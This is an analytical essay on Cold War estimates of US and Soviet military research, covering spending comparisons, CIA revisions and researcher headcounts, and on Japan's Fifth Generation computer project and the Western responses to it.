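The United States planned to spend $6.7 billion on military research in 1972, in 1968 prices. Soviet spending is about the same if rubles are converted at $1.30 each, and nearly four times as much at $3.50. It rises at every exchange rate, so the chart is better evidence for the direction of the trend than for its speed, and much weaker evidence for the size of the gap between the two countries.

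### How far behind were Soviet weapons?

Foster's office needed a measure of results to compare with spending. In fiscal year 1970, it began comparing about 100 weapons systems, and each side's achievements in space, from 1960 to 1968. For each kind of weapon, it estimated how many years the Soviet Union had taken to reach a level the United States had already reached. It stopped at 1968 because later intelligence on Soviet weapons was not firm enough.

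Where the data were incomplete or disputed, the office relied on judgement. It presented its comparisons to groups of Pentagon managers, weapons specialists and advisers. It combined the comparisons into five broad categories without using weighted averages, then adjusted the results to fit the consensus. The General Accounting Office says the office used the Delphi method, in which each expert gives an opinion, sees the group's replies and may then revise their answer. Officials said that disagreements rarely exceeded one year either way.

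The office concluded that the United States led in weapons by two to three years in both 1960 and 1968. It judged that the two countries were about even in space in 1960 and that the United States was two to three years ahead by 1968. The auditors had neither the time nor the expertise to test these judgements.

An error of one year is large when the lead is only two or three. If the lead in weapons had shrunk from three years to two, or grown from two to three, the office could still have reported no change. The experts who judged the leads worked in or for the Pentagon, and many of them would have known the spending estimates. Repeated rounds of discussion can make such a group agree more without making its judgments more accurate.

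### Did the money match the results?

Foster's office reasoned that a country extends its lead by making the greater effort. The lead in weapons had not changed between 1960 and 1968, so the office inferred that the two countries had put about the same effort into military research in those years. The American lead in space had grown, which implied an American effort 10 to 20 per cent greater than the Soviet one. The office compared these expectations with the spending estimates and announced a clear correlation. It said the conversion rate could be off by as much as 20 per cent and the spending would still fit the results.

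The auditors found that the fit depended on the deflator. Soviet spending needed none, on the usual assumption that rubles did not inflate because the state controlled prices and wages. American prices had clearly risen. An analyst could ignore this and use current dollars, correct for inflation across the whole economy, or use a special index for research, where costs had risen faster. Each choice gives a different comparison:

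| Deflator for US spending | US above Soviet, civil space, 1960–68 | US above Soviet, military research, 1960–68 | Soviet advantage in military research, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 11% | about $3 billion |
| Whole economy | 22% | 23% | about $4 billion |
| Research only | 29% | 31% | $5–6 billion |
| *Expected from the leads* | *10–20%* | *0%* | |

In military research, the United States had spent more by every method, although the two countries' results were supposedly equal. Foster's office said its estimates were accurate to about $1 billion a year, and that a larger difference would have shown up in the weapons. The American surplus over nine years was $6.5 billion in current dollars, or about $0.7 billion a year, which is within that limit. It was $13 billion, or about $1.5 billion a year, with the deflator for the whole economy, and about $2 billion a year with the research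 deflator. So the office's test succeeded only in current dollars, which its officials called the "hardest to justify on economic grounds".

Because the base year was 1968, correcting for inflation raises American spending before that year and lowers it afterwards, which widens the Soviet lead in 1971. The worse a method fits the 1960s, therefore, the larger the Soviet advantage it gives for 1971. With the research deflator, the Soviet Union was spending 92 per cent more than the United States that year. Foster's office preferred the deflator for the whole economy and settled on a gap of at least $3 billion, a moderate choice among the available figures.

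The two percentage columns for 1960 to 1968 are a bigger problem for the method because they are almost the same. The United States outspent the Soviet Union by a similar proportion in space and in weapons, yet it gained two to three years in space and nothing in weapons. If a surplus of 11 to 31 per cent can produce either result, analysts can't use a later Soviet surplus to predict how many years the lead will move.

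The CIA's *Comparisons of US and Soviet Expenditures for Selected Defense Programs* put spending on military research from 1965 to 1969 at about $50 billion for the United States and about $40 billion for the Soviet Union. By the end of that period, annual Soviet spending almost equalled American spending. On these figures, the United States spent about 25 per cent more over the five years, again while the lead in weapons supposedly held steady.

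Foster's office might have answered that weapons and space differ, or that a country behind in a field can keep up cheaply by copying. Both answers are plausible, but either would mean that the same money buys different amounts of progress in different fields or for different countries. The forecast for 1976 assumed that the amounts were the same.

### What the American total left out

Foster's comparison also included civil atomic research in the Soviet residual, because the analysts could not separate it, but counted only military atomic research in the American figure. Including civil atomic research would have added $0.8 billion to $1 billion a year to the American figure.

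The General Accounting Office also believed that the United States was doing more than $1 billion a year of military research that the Pentagon did not record as such. Contractors carried out their own research and charged much of it to the government as overhead on other contracts. The auditors calculated that more than $550 million of the research charged this way in 1970 fell outside the research accounts, though the Pentagon said it had already included about $300 million in its comparison. Contractors also paid for several hundred million dollars of research themselves. The Pentagon paid for improvements to existing engines and aircraft out of its purchasing budget. Private companies financed most American computer research, which had obvious military uses, while in the Soviet Union the state had to finance it.

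The Pentagon put the missing research at 15 per cent of the recorded total, or 20 per cent at most. It argued that the omission was fair because the Soviet Union also paid for such work outside its research budget. The auditors could not confirm this. If the auditors were right about both the atomic research and the unrecorded work, adding both to the American total would cut a $3 billion gap to about $1 billion.

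Counts of researchers did little to settle the matter. The Pentagon's research statement for one fiscal year listed 550,000 full-time research scientists in the Soviet Union and 540,000 in the United States. The following year's statement listed 745,000 Soviet scientists and engineers in research and 515,000 Americans. The Soviet lead grew from 2 per cent to 45 per cent between the two statements, perhaps because one counted full-time equivalents and the other counted everyone employed. Foster's office described the data as raw and said it had used them to support its conclusions, not to reach them. Other analysts later relied on headcounts alone.

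### The projection to 1976

For future American spending, the office used the Pentagon's own budget plans. For the Soviet Union, it considered three paths from 1970 onwards:

- Spending would continue along the straight line of the previous 20 years, as the economy grew by 5 per cent a year and military research took a rising share of it.
- Military research would stay at 3 per cent of the economy, its share in 1970, and grow with it.
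- Spending would stay frozen at its 1970 level of $10.5 billion.

The office chose the freeze, the lowest of the three, as its baseline. Even under a freeze, the Soviet Union would spend about $3 billion a year more than the United States. The office argued that Soviet planners would find a freeze attractive, because they could give all future growth in research to the civilian economy and still be ahead in military technology by the mid-1970s.

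The General Accounting Office calls the procedure a "judgmental model" and gives no formula for converting the $3 billion into years of lead. Cumulative spending provides a rough check. Adjusted with the deflator for the whole economy, American spending from 1960 to 1968 exceeded Soviet spending by $13 billion. If the Soviet Union then outspent the United States by about $1 billion in 1969, rising to $4 billion in 1971, and by $3 billion a year after that, it would have made up the difference during 1973. Foster's officials said that tests of a prototype usually became visible three to four years after the decision to spend the money, so Soviet prototypes would have caught up with American ones in 1976 or 1977.

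On the office's figures, the Soviet Union could just about have caught up with the United States by 1976. The check leaves out research before 1960, when the United States was already ahead, and including it would make the catch-up date later. A Soviet lead of several years by 1976 is hard to derive from these figures.

The auditors thought the method might be useful for showing trends and the apparent size of the Soviet effort, but had reservations about using it to measure spending gaps. They found that Soviet secrecy had left too little data for a realistic estimate. Dollar figures were at best rough guides, and assessments of weapons could lend them general support but could not make them more precise. This seems right, although the method can show only that Soviet spending was rising, not how fast. Depending on the conversion rate, spending could have risen by half or doubled in four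 years.

### What had happened by 1976

In 1976, the Defense Department again compared the two countries' military research, looking at the quality of the resulting weapons as well as numerical indicators. It concluded that the United States still had a technological lead in most areas crucial to its security, according to *Evaluating the Status of Defense Technology* (1977), published in the department's periodical *Commanders Digest*. The finding is more credible because the Pentagon had little reason to play down the Soviet threat when it was asking for money.

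The opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing during the 1979–1980 Congress was that the Soviet Union had outspent the United States on military research for ten years and had made significant advances, but that the United States still had "a clear margin of technological superiority". Neither this statement nor the 1976 assessment gives the lead in years. The U.S. lead may well have shrunk, and "most areas" allows for a Soviet lead in some, but the two statements rule out a general Soviet lead of several years.

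The forecast was conditional, and as far as anyone could tell, the inputs moved at least as far in the Soviet Union's favour as Foster's office had assumed. The CIA later estimated that Soviet research spending kept rising through the 1970s, though more slowly than before. According to Becker, American military spending as a whole didn't start rising again until 1977, so a sudden American effort is unlikely to explain why the American lead survived.

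Either the estimates exaggerated the Soviet effort, or Soviet research produced less for the money than American research did. The later record doesn't show which is right, because the claim that the Soviet Union was outspending the United States came from the same kind of estimate. There were signs of low productivity in 1971, when the General Accounting Office mentioned reports that most Soviet scientists had inferior equipment and that the country was seriously short of computers. A dollar total would not have shown such a shortage, since two laboratories that cost the same add the same amount to it, even if one is badly equipped.

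### The CIA's revision of 1976

In May 1976, the CIA announced that it had badly underestimated what the Soviet Union spent on defence. The retired CIA economist James Noren gives the figures in his chapter of Haines and Leggett's *Watching the Bear*, a collection of essays on the agency's Soviet analysis. All are in 1970 prices:

| | Estimate in 1975 | Estimate in May 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet defence spending in 1970, billion rubles | 29 | 40–50 |
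| Soviet defence spending in 1975, billion rubles | 34 | 55–60 |
| Yearly growth | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of the economy | under 8% | 11–13% |

About 90 per cent of the increase in the CIA's estimate came from a new understanding of Soviet prices and costs. The agency produced most of its estimate by direct costing, which meant counting missiles, ships, aircraft and soldiers, multiplying each count by a unit cost, and adding up the results. Where it had no Soviet price for a weapon, it estimated the cost in dollars and converted that to rubles. Its counts were mostly sound, but its ruble prices were far too low. The CIA had not discovered a larger army, and the dollar cost of reproducing the Soviet forces hardly changed.

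This was an error in the same kind of ratio that Foster's office had used, though the CIA had converted dollars to rubles and Foster's office converted rubles to dollars. Before the revision, CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending* put the cost of reproducing the 1974 defence and space programmes in the United States at more than $100 billion, and Soviet spending at about 28 billion rubles. At those figures, a ruble bought more than $3 worth of defence. At the revised figure of 55 billion rubles or more, it bought about $2 worth.

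Many people in Washington took the revision as proof of a greater Soviet threat. But if the CIA had misjudged research prices in the same way, correcting them would have lowered the dollar estimate of Soviet research, because each ruble in the science budget would have bought less than the CIA had assumed.

The revision did not make the research estimate more reliable. In December 1976, according to CIA's *Methods for Estimating the Costs of Soviet Defense Activities*, research was the only part of the total that the agency still estimated from Soviet financial data, and it gave those figures its "lowest confidence". Satellites could photograph missile silos but could not show how much a laboratory's work had cost. The agency's analysts took the published science figures, tried to remove double counting and separate military from civilian work, and converted the result using ratios from industries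 such as missile and aircraft production.

### How reviewers judged the CIA

The announcement satisfied almost nobody. Becker recalls a "chorus of frank disbelief" that prices alone could explain so large a change. Critics who favoured higher American defence spending said it confirmed what they had argued for years. Some on the other side suspected that the CIA had given in to pressure from the Pentagon. Representative Les Aspin accepted the new figures but found them more reassuring, because if defence already took such a large share of the Soviet economy, it would be hard to expand much further. A press article, *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, quoted long-standing critics who thought the agency's model of the Soviet economy bore little relation to reality.

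Becker himself was more favourable to comparisons of military spending, which he thought were necessary because nothing else could combine tanks, ships and soldiers in one measure. He accepted that the CIA might be missing some Soviet activities but saw little evidence that the shortfall was significant. He thought the revision had shown that the ratios between rubles and dollars were the weakest part of the method. He wanted the agency to publish comparisons in rubles alongside those in dollars, and to examine in public the problems of making them.

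After raising its estimate of Soviet growth to 4 to 5 per cent a year, the agency made a different mistake by continuing to forecast that rate into the early 1980s. In 1983, it announced that Soviet weapons purchases had been flat since 1976 and that total defence spending had slowed substantially. According to the CIA's history, senior officials at the agency and in the Defense Department strongly resisted the new figures because President Reagan's military build-up was accelerating. Three years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that the CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency had moved the start of the slowdown back to 1974.

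This error distorted forecasts more than the error of 1976 because overestimating growth made every projection too high, by a wider margin each year. The earlier mistake was about Soviet prices, which could change the estimated burden on the economy without changing the number of weapons. The CIA took about seven years to notice the growth error, even though it was counting the weapons by satellite.

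These episodes damaged the agency's standing. An outside panel led by Ivan Selin reviewed the agency's estimates, and David Chu, an assistant secretary of defense, told the panel that distrust of them was increasing. James Locher, who worked for the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the large shifts, "as in 1976", were a problem for senators. Noren regrets that confidence fell just as the agency's information on Soviet forces was getting much better.

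Later judgements in Haines and Leggett's collection are more favourable. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow from 1987 to 1991, writes that American intelligence on the Soviet Union was "right more often than not". Noren and his co-author Noel Firth argue that without the CIA's spending estimates, Americans would have held a more alarming view of Soviet military programmes and spent far more on defence. Noren had spent his career on this work, and nobody can test what Congress would have done without the estimates. The argument is also strongest for weapons and forces, where the CIA could check its spending figures against things it had counted, which it could not do for the research budget.

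## Counting Soviet scientists instead of rubles, 1970 to 1979

Ruble estimates of Soviet military research depended so heavily on prices and conversion rates that some analysts proposed counting researchers instead. *A Manpower, Budget, Structure, Synergism (MBSS) Model* (Brown, 1983) used this approach to compare American and Soviet military and space research for each year from 1970 to 1979. Brown concluded that by 1979 the Soviet Union had about 2.4 times as many effective researchers in these fields as the United States. The work was a doctoral dissertation funded by the Pentagon, and Brown avoided all classified documents.

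Brown had several complaints about using money to measure Soviet research. Published ruble estimates of Soviet military and space research in 1975 differed by nearly four to one, partly because the lower estimates left out space research. In 1978 the CIA still called its figure for Soviet research spending "the least reliable of our estimates". Soviet prices were also hard to interpret. A truck might cost a collective farm 40,000 rubles, another state enterprise 10,000 and a foreign buyer 4,000, and American analysts didn't know which price applied to the army.

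Researchers seemed a better unit of measurement than rubles. By one estimate, pay and other costs that rise with the number of staff made up at least 70 per cent of spending on most national research programmes. The Soviet statistical office also published the number of "scientific workers" every year, so analysts did not have to derive it from a budget.

### From 928,000 scientific workers to 591,000 researchers

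The Soviet term covered more people than its American counterpart. It included anyone with an advanced degree or academic title, whatever job they now did, as well as historians, literary scholars and university staff who mostly taught. It left out graduate students. Murray Feshbach, an expert on the Soviet population at the US Commerce Department, adjusted the figures to match American statistics, which count natural scientists and engineers in full-time equivalents (two people who each spend half their time on research count as one). Brown set out Feshbach's steps as a worksheet:

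| Step, for 1970 | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Official count of scientific workers | | 927,709 |
| Remove social sciences and humanities | −200,812 | 726,897 |
| Remove university staff who also teach | −194,690 | 532,207 |
| Add back a quarter of them, for their research time | +48,673 | 580,880 |
| Remove people with titles who do no research | −4,357 | 576,523 |
| Add graduate students' research time | +14,237 | 590,760 |

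The United States had about 550,000 researchers in 1970. The official Soviet figure is 69 per cent higher, but Feshbach's corrected figure is only 7 per cent higher.

Some of the steps are judgement calls. If Soviet university staff spent half their time on research instead of a quarter, the total rises by 49,000. If social scientists are included and only the humanities are left out, it rises by 71,000.

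Feshbach's steps make the fields and working hours comparable, but they treat a Soviet degree as equal to an American one. Many Soviet engineers had earned their degrees through evening or correspondence courses while working. If two-fifths of Soviet researchers had trained that way and were three-quarters as productive as the others, the effective number of researchers would be a tenth lower. None of Brown's later adjustments accounts for this difference in training.

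### How many of them worked on weapons and space?

The statistical office did not publish the size of the defence ministries' research institutes, so Brown had to assume what share of scientists did military and space work. He used 48 to 64 per cent for industrial ministries and enterprises and a quarter for the Academy of Sciences, and treated universities much like the Academy. He added some of the military officers whom the Defence Ministry stationed at institutes and factories to check the work. His estimate for 1970 was 286,000 to 356,000 people, with a midpoint of 321,000.

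The evidence for the military share was poor. Estimates ranged from 40 to 80 per cent of all Soviet research. Malcolm Currie, a senior Pentagon research official, told Congress that 90 per cent of qualified Soviet scientists worked on military and space projects, then revised the figure to between 60 and 70 per cent. Brown relied partly on the defence industry's share of the value of Soviet machinery output, about 58 or 59 per cent, but that figure depended on Soviet prices, which he had set out to avoid.

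A scientist's employer did not reliably show whether the scientist did military work either. In *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a RAND report for the National Academy of Sciences, Alexander (1982) notes that several of the nine ministries that produced weapons also made substantial civilian goods. Civilian institutes had also increased their support for the military severalfold since the 1960s. A count of military scientists based on employers would therefore include some who did civilian work and miss some at civilian institutes who did military work.

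Brown tried to cross-check his estimate. He took the 7.5 million people who worked in the branches of Soviet engineering most involved in weapons in 1972 and assumed, from American experience, that 4.2 per cent were research scientists or engineers. That gives 315,000, which he thought lay near the top of his range, but it is 12 per cent below his own count of 356,000 for that year. He also thought 7 per cent was closer to the American ratio in high-technology industries, which would give 525,000, so the check doesn't constrain the estimate much.

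### The American count came from budgets

The American figure was harder to find. Brown asked, through a senator's office, how many scientists worked on Pentagon research, and was told that neither the Pentagon nor the National Science Foundation collected the number. He had to estimate it from spending, in two ways.

In the first, he divided the money paid to outside contractors by the cost of employing one scientist, which he put at 2.4 to 3.6 times the scientist's salary. Adding the government's own staff gave 206,000 to 282,000 people for 1970, or up to half of all American researchers. He thought this was too high, so he raised the assumed salaries by 10 per cent and allowed for NASA's heavy spending on hardware. This gave 184,000 to 233,000, which he found "more reasonable".

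The second way was to go through the economy industry by industry. In 1970, aircraft and missile makers employed 92,200 research scientists and engineers, and the federal government paid for 77 per cent of the industry's research, so he counted 71,500 of them. Doing the same elsewhere gave these totals for 1970:

| Employer | Military and space researchers |
|---|---|
| Federal government | 52,400 |
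| Industry | 133,100 |
| Universities | 26,500 |
| Contract research centres and non-profits | 21,200 |
| Total | 233,200 |

He used the second method for his yearly figures, counting only researchers whom the government paid. American makers of computers and office machines employed 42,300 researchers, but the count leaves out 36,000 of them because their companies funded the work. In the Soviet Union, according to Alexander, computers came under the Ministry of Radio Industry, one of the nine weapons ministries. Engineers doing similar work could therefore be included in the Soviet count but not the American one.

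### The multipliers

Brown then converted both headcounts into effective researchers. A multiplier above one, which he called an enhancer, stands for something that makes a country's researchers more productive. A multiplier below one, a detractor, stands for something that wastes their time. He considered only influences that he thought would change the comparison by at least 5 per cent in some year, and ended up with five:

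| Group | Influence | Country | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of priorities | Detailed central planning | Soviet Union | 1.10 |
| Control of resources | Programmes stopped and restarted | United States | 0.95–0.97 |
| Control of resources | Staff turnover | United States | 0.95–0.97 |
| Control of resources | Computers and copying machines | United States | 1.01–1.05 |
| Control of adverse conditions | Time spent working out bonuses | Soviet Union | 0.96 |

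For the United States in 1970, the three multipliers were 0.97, 0.97 and 1.01. Their product, 0.95, reduces 233,000 researchers to 221,000 effective ones. The product of the two Soviet multipliers is 1.06 in every year. The dissertation gives the Soviet headcount for 1970 as 321,000 in one table but 304,000 in the table that applies the multipliers, and does not explain the difference. A headcount of 304,000 gives an effective total of 322,000, which is 1.46 times the American total. With 321,000, the ratio is 1.54.

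These are the results for the whole decade, in thousands, with the ratio worked out from the two adjusted columns:

| Year | US headcount | US effective | Soviet headcount | Soviet effective | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 233 | 221 | 304 | 322 | 1.5 |
| 1971 | 214 | 203 | 330 | 350 | 1.7 |
| 1972 | 201 | 193 | 356 | 377 | 2.0 |
| 1973 | 197 | 185 | 382 | 405 | 2.2 |
| 1974 | 189 | 178 | 408 | 432 | 2.4 |
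| 1975 | 188 | 177 | 433 | 459 | 2.6 |
| 1976 | 188 | 181 | 440 | 466 | 2.6 |
| 1977 | 194 | 188 | 447 | 474 | 2.5 |
| 1978 | 200 | 194 | 454 | 481 | 2.5 |
| 1979 | 205 | 199 | 460 | 487 | 2.4 |
| Total | | 1,919 | | 4,253 | 2.2 |

Brown calculated the Soviet military and space share only for 1970, 1975 and 1979. The other seven headcounts in the Soviet column lie on straight lines between those years, rising by about 26,000 a year until 1975 and by about 7,000 a year after that. Three points are too few to show that the sharp slowdown in 1975 reflects a change in Soviet policy, especially as the 1970 point has two values.

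### What evidence fixed the multipliers?

Very little evidence supported these multipliers. The largest, 1.10 for Soviet planning, comes from a footnote that gives it as the author's own estimate. Feshbach had removed economists from the headcount, and four of the ten percentage points put them back on the grounds that weapons designers needed them to control costs. Another four points represent the people who drew up the research plans. Most of this "enhancer" therefore corrects the headcount, and only about two points are left for any benefit of steady priorities.

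The multiplier for American turnover is at least based on a calculation. If a quarter of the staff leave each year and each replacement needs 30 working days to learn the job, a laboratory loses about 3 per cent of its working time. But the 25 per cent came from a report on engineers in California in 1982, after the period in question. Engineers who change jobs also take what they know to their next employer, and the multiplier does not include this benefit.

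Brown's most doubtful estimate is for computers, where he valued the American advantage at 5 per cent. By 1979 most American researchers could use a computer, while Soviet writers in the mid-1970s were still complaining about slide rules and abacuses. His sources show that the Soviet Union was short of computers and copying machines, but not how much research time was lost as a result, and 5 per cent looks low for a field that includes missile guidance and spaceflight.

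He also had a sensible rule that the same attribute could not count as a gain for one country and a loss for the other. He arguably broke it by giving the Soviets a bonus for firm priorities and the Americans a penalty for stopping and restarting programmes, since both reflect how steadily a government sticks to its plans.

Better values may not have existed. Alexander warns that little is known about how science becomes useful products in any country, and even less about what affects the process.

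### What moves the ratio

The multipliers affect the result less than the other two factors do. In 1979 the Soviet Union had 1.40 times as many researchers of all kinds as the United States, by Feshbach's count. Brown put 54 per cent of Soviet researchers in military and space work, against 34 per cent of Americans, which raises the ratio by a factor of 1.60. This factor is the largest of the three and has the weakest evidence. The multipliers add a factor of only 1.09. The product of all three is 2.45, which Brown reported as 2.4.

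Changing one thing at a time for 1979 gives:

| Change | Soviet to US ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2.45 |
| No multipliers at all | 2.24 |
| Soviet planning worth nothing (1.00, not 1.10) | 2.23 |
| American computers worth 25% instead of 5% | 2.06 |
| Extra Soviet multiplier of 0.8 for poor equipment | 1.96 |
| 40% of Soviet researchers on military and space work | 1.82 |
| 80% of Soviet researchers on military and space work | 3.64 |

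The ratio is proportional to each Soviet multiplier, so a 10 per cent error in one produces a 10 per cent error in the ratio. No single change here removes the Soviet advantage. The two countries would be level only if each Soviet researcher were about 40 per cent as productive as the multipliers already imply. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the Soviet Union had more people on this work, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The published range for the military share alone allows a ratio anywhere from 1.8 to 3.6, a spread of two to one. That is better than four to one, but it falls short of the "more finite" comparison that Brown hoped for.

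### Are people a better measure than money?

Counting scientists avoids some of the problems of counting rubles. The Soviet figure needs no conversion rate or deflator, even when an analyst adds up a decade of work. The total number of scientists is also hard to hide, because each one takes years to train and universities, institutes and official statistics all leave evidence of the total. A state can much more easily hide which projects its scientists work on, and this caused problems for the Soviet count. The American count still depended on money, because budgets and salaries determined how many researchers there were.

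A deeper objection is that counting only people leaves out equipment. Soviet research relied more on labour and less on machines than American research did, and Brown himself said the same of the two countries' defence efforts in general. A headcount therefore measures the input that the Soviet Union had in abundance, which may help to explain why he found a larger gap than the CIA did. The agency estimated that Soviet military research cost 50 percent more in dollars than American research over 1971 to 1980, and about twice as much in the late 1970s. Brown wrote that his figures were conservative and took the wider gap as a sign of Soviet commitment, but it could equally mean that Soviet laboratories used extra staff to make up for missing instruments.

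Brown made no dated forecast, but he warned that if Soviet scientists achieved a major breakthrough, the country had the resources to turn it quickly into a weapon and leave the rest of the world "hostage to their superiority". By his count, the Soviet Union had put in 2.3 million more effective researcher-years than the United States during the 1970s. Yet the Senate hearing at the end of the decade opened with a claim of clear American technological superiority.

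He pointed to a different kind of result, the many new Soviet tanks, aircraft and missiles that entered production. Alexander's account of Soviet weapons design shows how both observations could be true. Designers had strong reasons to avoid advanced technology, so they mostly reused existing parts and gradually improved earlier models. In this way, a large research workforce could produce a steady supply of new weapons without overtaking the United States in technology.

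## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982 to 1992

In October 1981, the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build computers that could reason, hold a conversation and understand pictures. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, responded in 1983 with a book warning that Japan could take the lead in computing. In a magazine version of their argument, *The fifth generation* (1984), they expected Japan to have an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world" by about the middle of the 1990s.

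Japan was an economic rival of the United States but also its military ally, and it hid very little about the project. Foreigners could read the plan, attend the conferences and visit the laboratory. Secrecy had made estimates of Soviet research unreliable, but it can't explain why this forecast failed.

### The plan and the budget

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent three years and well over a hundred committee meetings choosing the technology. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the project by Koichi Furukawa, who had worked on it.

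MITI chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer answers questions by drawing inferences from them. Given that Ann is Ben's mother, that Ben is Cara's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can infer that Ann is Cara's grandmother. MITI aimed to build a prototype with 1,000 processors working in parallel, which together would make 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second. It allowed three years for the basic technology, four for subsystems and three for the full prototype, and later added an eleventh year.

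Most of the work took place at the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), which opened in Tokyo in April 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi. Eight electronics companies and two national laboratories lent it researchers for three years at a time, and Fuchi insisted on people under 35. ICOT had 40 researchers in its first summer. *Government-Sponsored Collaborative Research to Promote Information Technology* (Ray, 1993) lists 50 researchers in 1985, about 100 at the end of 1990, and 184 different people over the first ten years.

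Kahaner's summary gives the budget by stage, all of it from MITI:

| Stage | Fiscal years | Billion yen | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic technology | 1982–84 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Subsystems | 1985–88 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Full prototype | 1989–91 | 21 | 7.0 |
| Extra year | 1992 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Total | | about 54 | |

The Fifth Generation project received only half the funding MITI had proposed, according to Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*. In 1981 the government had announced about $450 million, which was then about 100 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the final total at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.5 million. The yen had risen so much by the end that the final total was 93 per cent of the announced amount in dollars, so comparing only the dollar totals would miss the cut.

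### What the forecast was based on

Feigenbaum and McCorduck relied on the published plan, the announced money, the several hundred top scientists the government expected to involve, and a visit to ICOT in August 1982. They were impressed by Fuchi, who had told his hardware team to cut a two-year schedule to eighteen months. They also pointed to high newspaper circulation and good schools as signs of a national passion for knowledge. Lehmann-Haupt (1983) wrote in a New York Times review that their book "points with a trembling finger" at Japan's commitment.

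None of this measured what Japanese AI could do. The forecast had no trend in capability to extend, so it relied on the plan's goals and on a judgement that the Japanese were determined enough to reach them.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck also reported warning signs from the visit. The only computers they saw in the office were a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and some terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. Some of the companies expected the project to embarrass Japan and had sent staff only under pressure from MITI.

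John McCarthy, who created Lisp, the main programming language of American AI, was more doubtful. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) separated the plan into two parts. Building parallel machines for logic programs was "a straightforward engineering task" and would almost certainly succeed. Getting computers to handle knowledge intelligently was less certain, because goals such as common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked at ICOT who was working on common sense, he was told that no one was. He doubted that people on three-year loans from computer companies were suited to the problem. He also noted that ICOT's 40 people were a tiny part of Japan's computer effort.

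McCarthy had the same data as Feigenbaum and McCorduck but made a better forecast by asking what the researchers were working on and whether money could speed up that work.

MITI's past projects were another guide, and their record was mixed. Ray describes a joint chip project of 1976 to 1980 that cost 72 billion yen, after which Japanese firms led the world in very dense chips. The project did much to persuade Western governments that Japanese joint research worked, but its firms were catching up with IBM on products they already meant to sell. MITI's joint software projects had mostly failed. Cusumano writes that in one of them, 200 engineers with a 2 billion yen subsidy failed to produce a usable common programming language in six years. The Fifth Generation was partly a software project, and it had no leader to catch up with.

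By August 1984, the New York Times had reported that the government had halved the planned funding for the second stage and that ICOT had cut back its work on vision, speech and translation, according to a summary in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Laws, 1984). The first stage had finished on schedule. Fuchi said he would have found it hard to spend 100 billion yen, since AI researchers were rare in Japan and the companies were reluctant to lend more. Actual spending still doubled between the first and second stages, so a chart of the yearly budget would have shown rapid growth just as ICOT was narrowing its goals.

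### The American and British responses

Rival governments used the project to justify a larger role in computer research, and Ray cites a count of about 20 national programmes that followed it.

In the United States, companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Texas. The Defense Department began the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly to meet the Japanese challenge. Its aims included tanks that could navigate on their own, according to a 1992 New York Times story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Cusumano puts the initiative's budget at $600 million over five years, and MCC's at $70 million a year in 1989.

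By Ishikawa's figures, the Fifth Generation project cost about $38 million a year. The Strategic Computing Initiative alone had about three times that budget, and MCC had nearly twice. The programmes differed in scope, and the Japanese figure excludes what the companies spent in their own laboratories. Still, the Americans were responding to a project much smaller than their own programmes.

Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme. British officials had first explored working with Japan, but found that the Japanese mainly wanted access to British academics' knowledge of AI. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reportedly compared such cooperation to working with "a vacuum cleaner". The government justified Alvey as a way to make British computing and electronics more competitive. The programme was meant to be the first stage of a ten-year plan but received only five years of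 funding. At its height, about 2,000 researchers worked on 200 projects.

Ray helped evaluate the Alvey programme. He and his colleagues found that it had met technical targets and brought universities and companies closer, but that British firms had lost market share while it ran and foreign buyers had acquired all or part of several major ones. Ray argues that Western governments had overestimated Japanese joint research and copied it without the conditions that made it work in Japan.

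In 1983, McCarthy warned against a unified government plan for AI research. He wrote that the Apollo programme could follow a precise plan because it did not depend on new scientific discoveries, whereas nobody could tell which AI research would matter. He wanted funders to support proposals that researchers came up with themselves.

### What ICOT built

ICOT first built a workstation for running logic programs one step at a time, then a series of parallel machines. It had started with the logic language Prolog, which had no built-in way to run tasks in parallel, so ICOT's researchers developed a new language, KL1. They also wrote an operating system, a database system for storing knowledge, a theorem prover, and trial programs for legal reasoning and genetics.

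| Goal in the plan | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 processors in one prototype | About 1,000 across all the machines; 256 in each of the three largest on show in 1992 |
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | 150 million |
| Understanding speech and pictures | Cut back in 1984 |
| Letting non-specialists write programs easily | Only limited progress by late 1989 |

The count of about 1,000 processors comes from ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*. The speed comes from Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe's *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993), and is within the planned range but near the bottom. Furukawa's projection of hardware trends implied that a large machine might reach the top of the range, 1 billion, around 2000.

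McCarthy's division of the plan held up well. ICOT did most of the engineering and achieved little on the goals that needed discoveries.

Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that ICOT's applications existed only as demonstrations. When MITI wound the project up, Tech Monitor reported that the companies had built one-off prototypes but had not put them into production. In 1992 the government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners, but most of it ran only on ICOT's special machines. MITI then paid for a two-year follow-on project to make it run on ordinary computers.

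### Was the effort smaller than it looked?

One explanation is that foreign observers misread the project's funding and staffing. Feigenbaum and McCorduck reported that companies would at least match the government's $450 million, for a total of about 200 billion yen, nearly four times what the project eventually spent. The companies paid nothing, and the government covered the cost of the researchers they lent. Observers also expected several hundred top scientists, but the project had about 100 young engineers at any one time.

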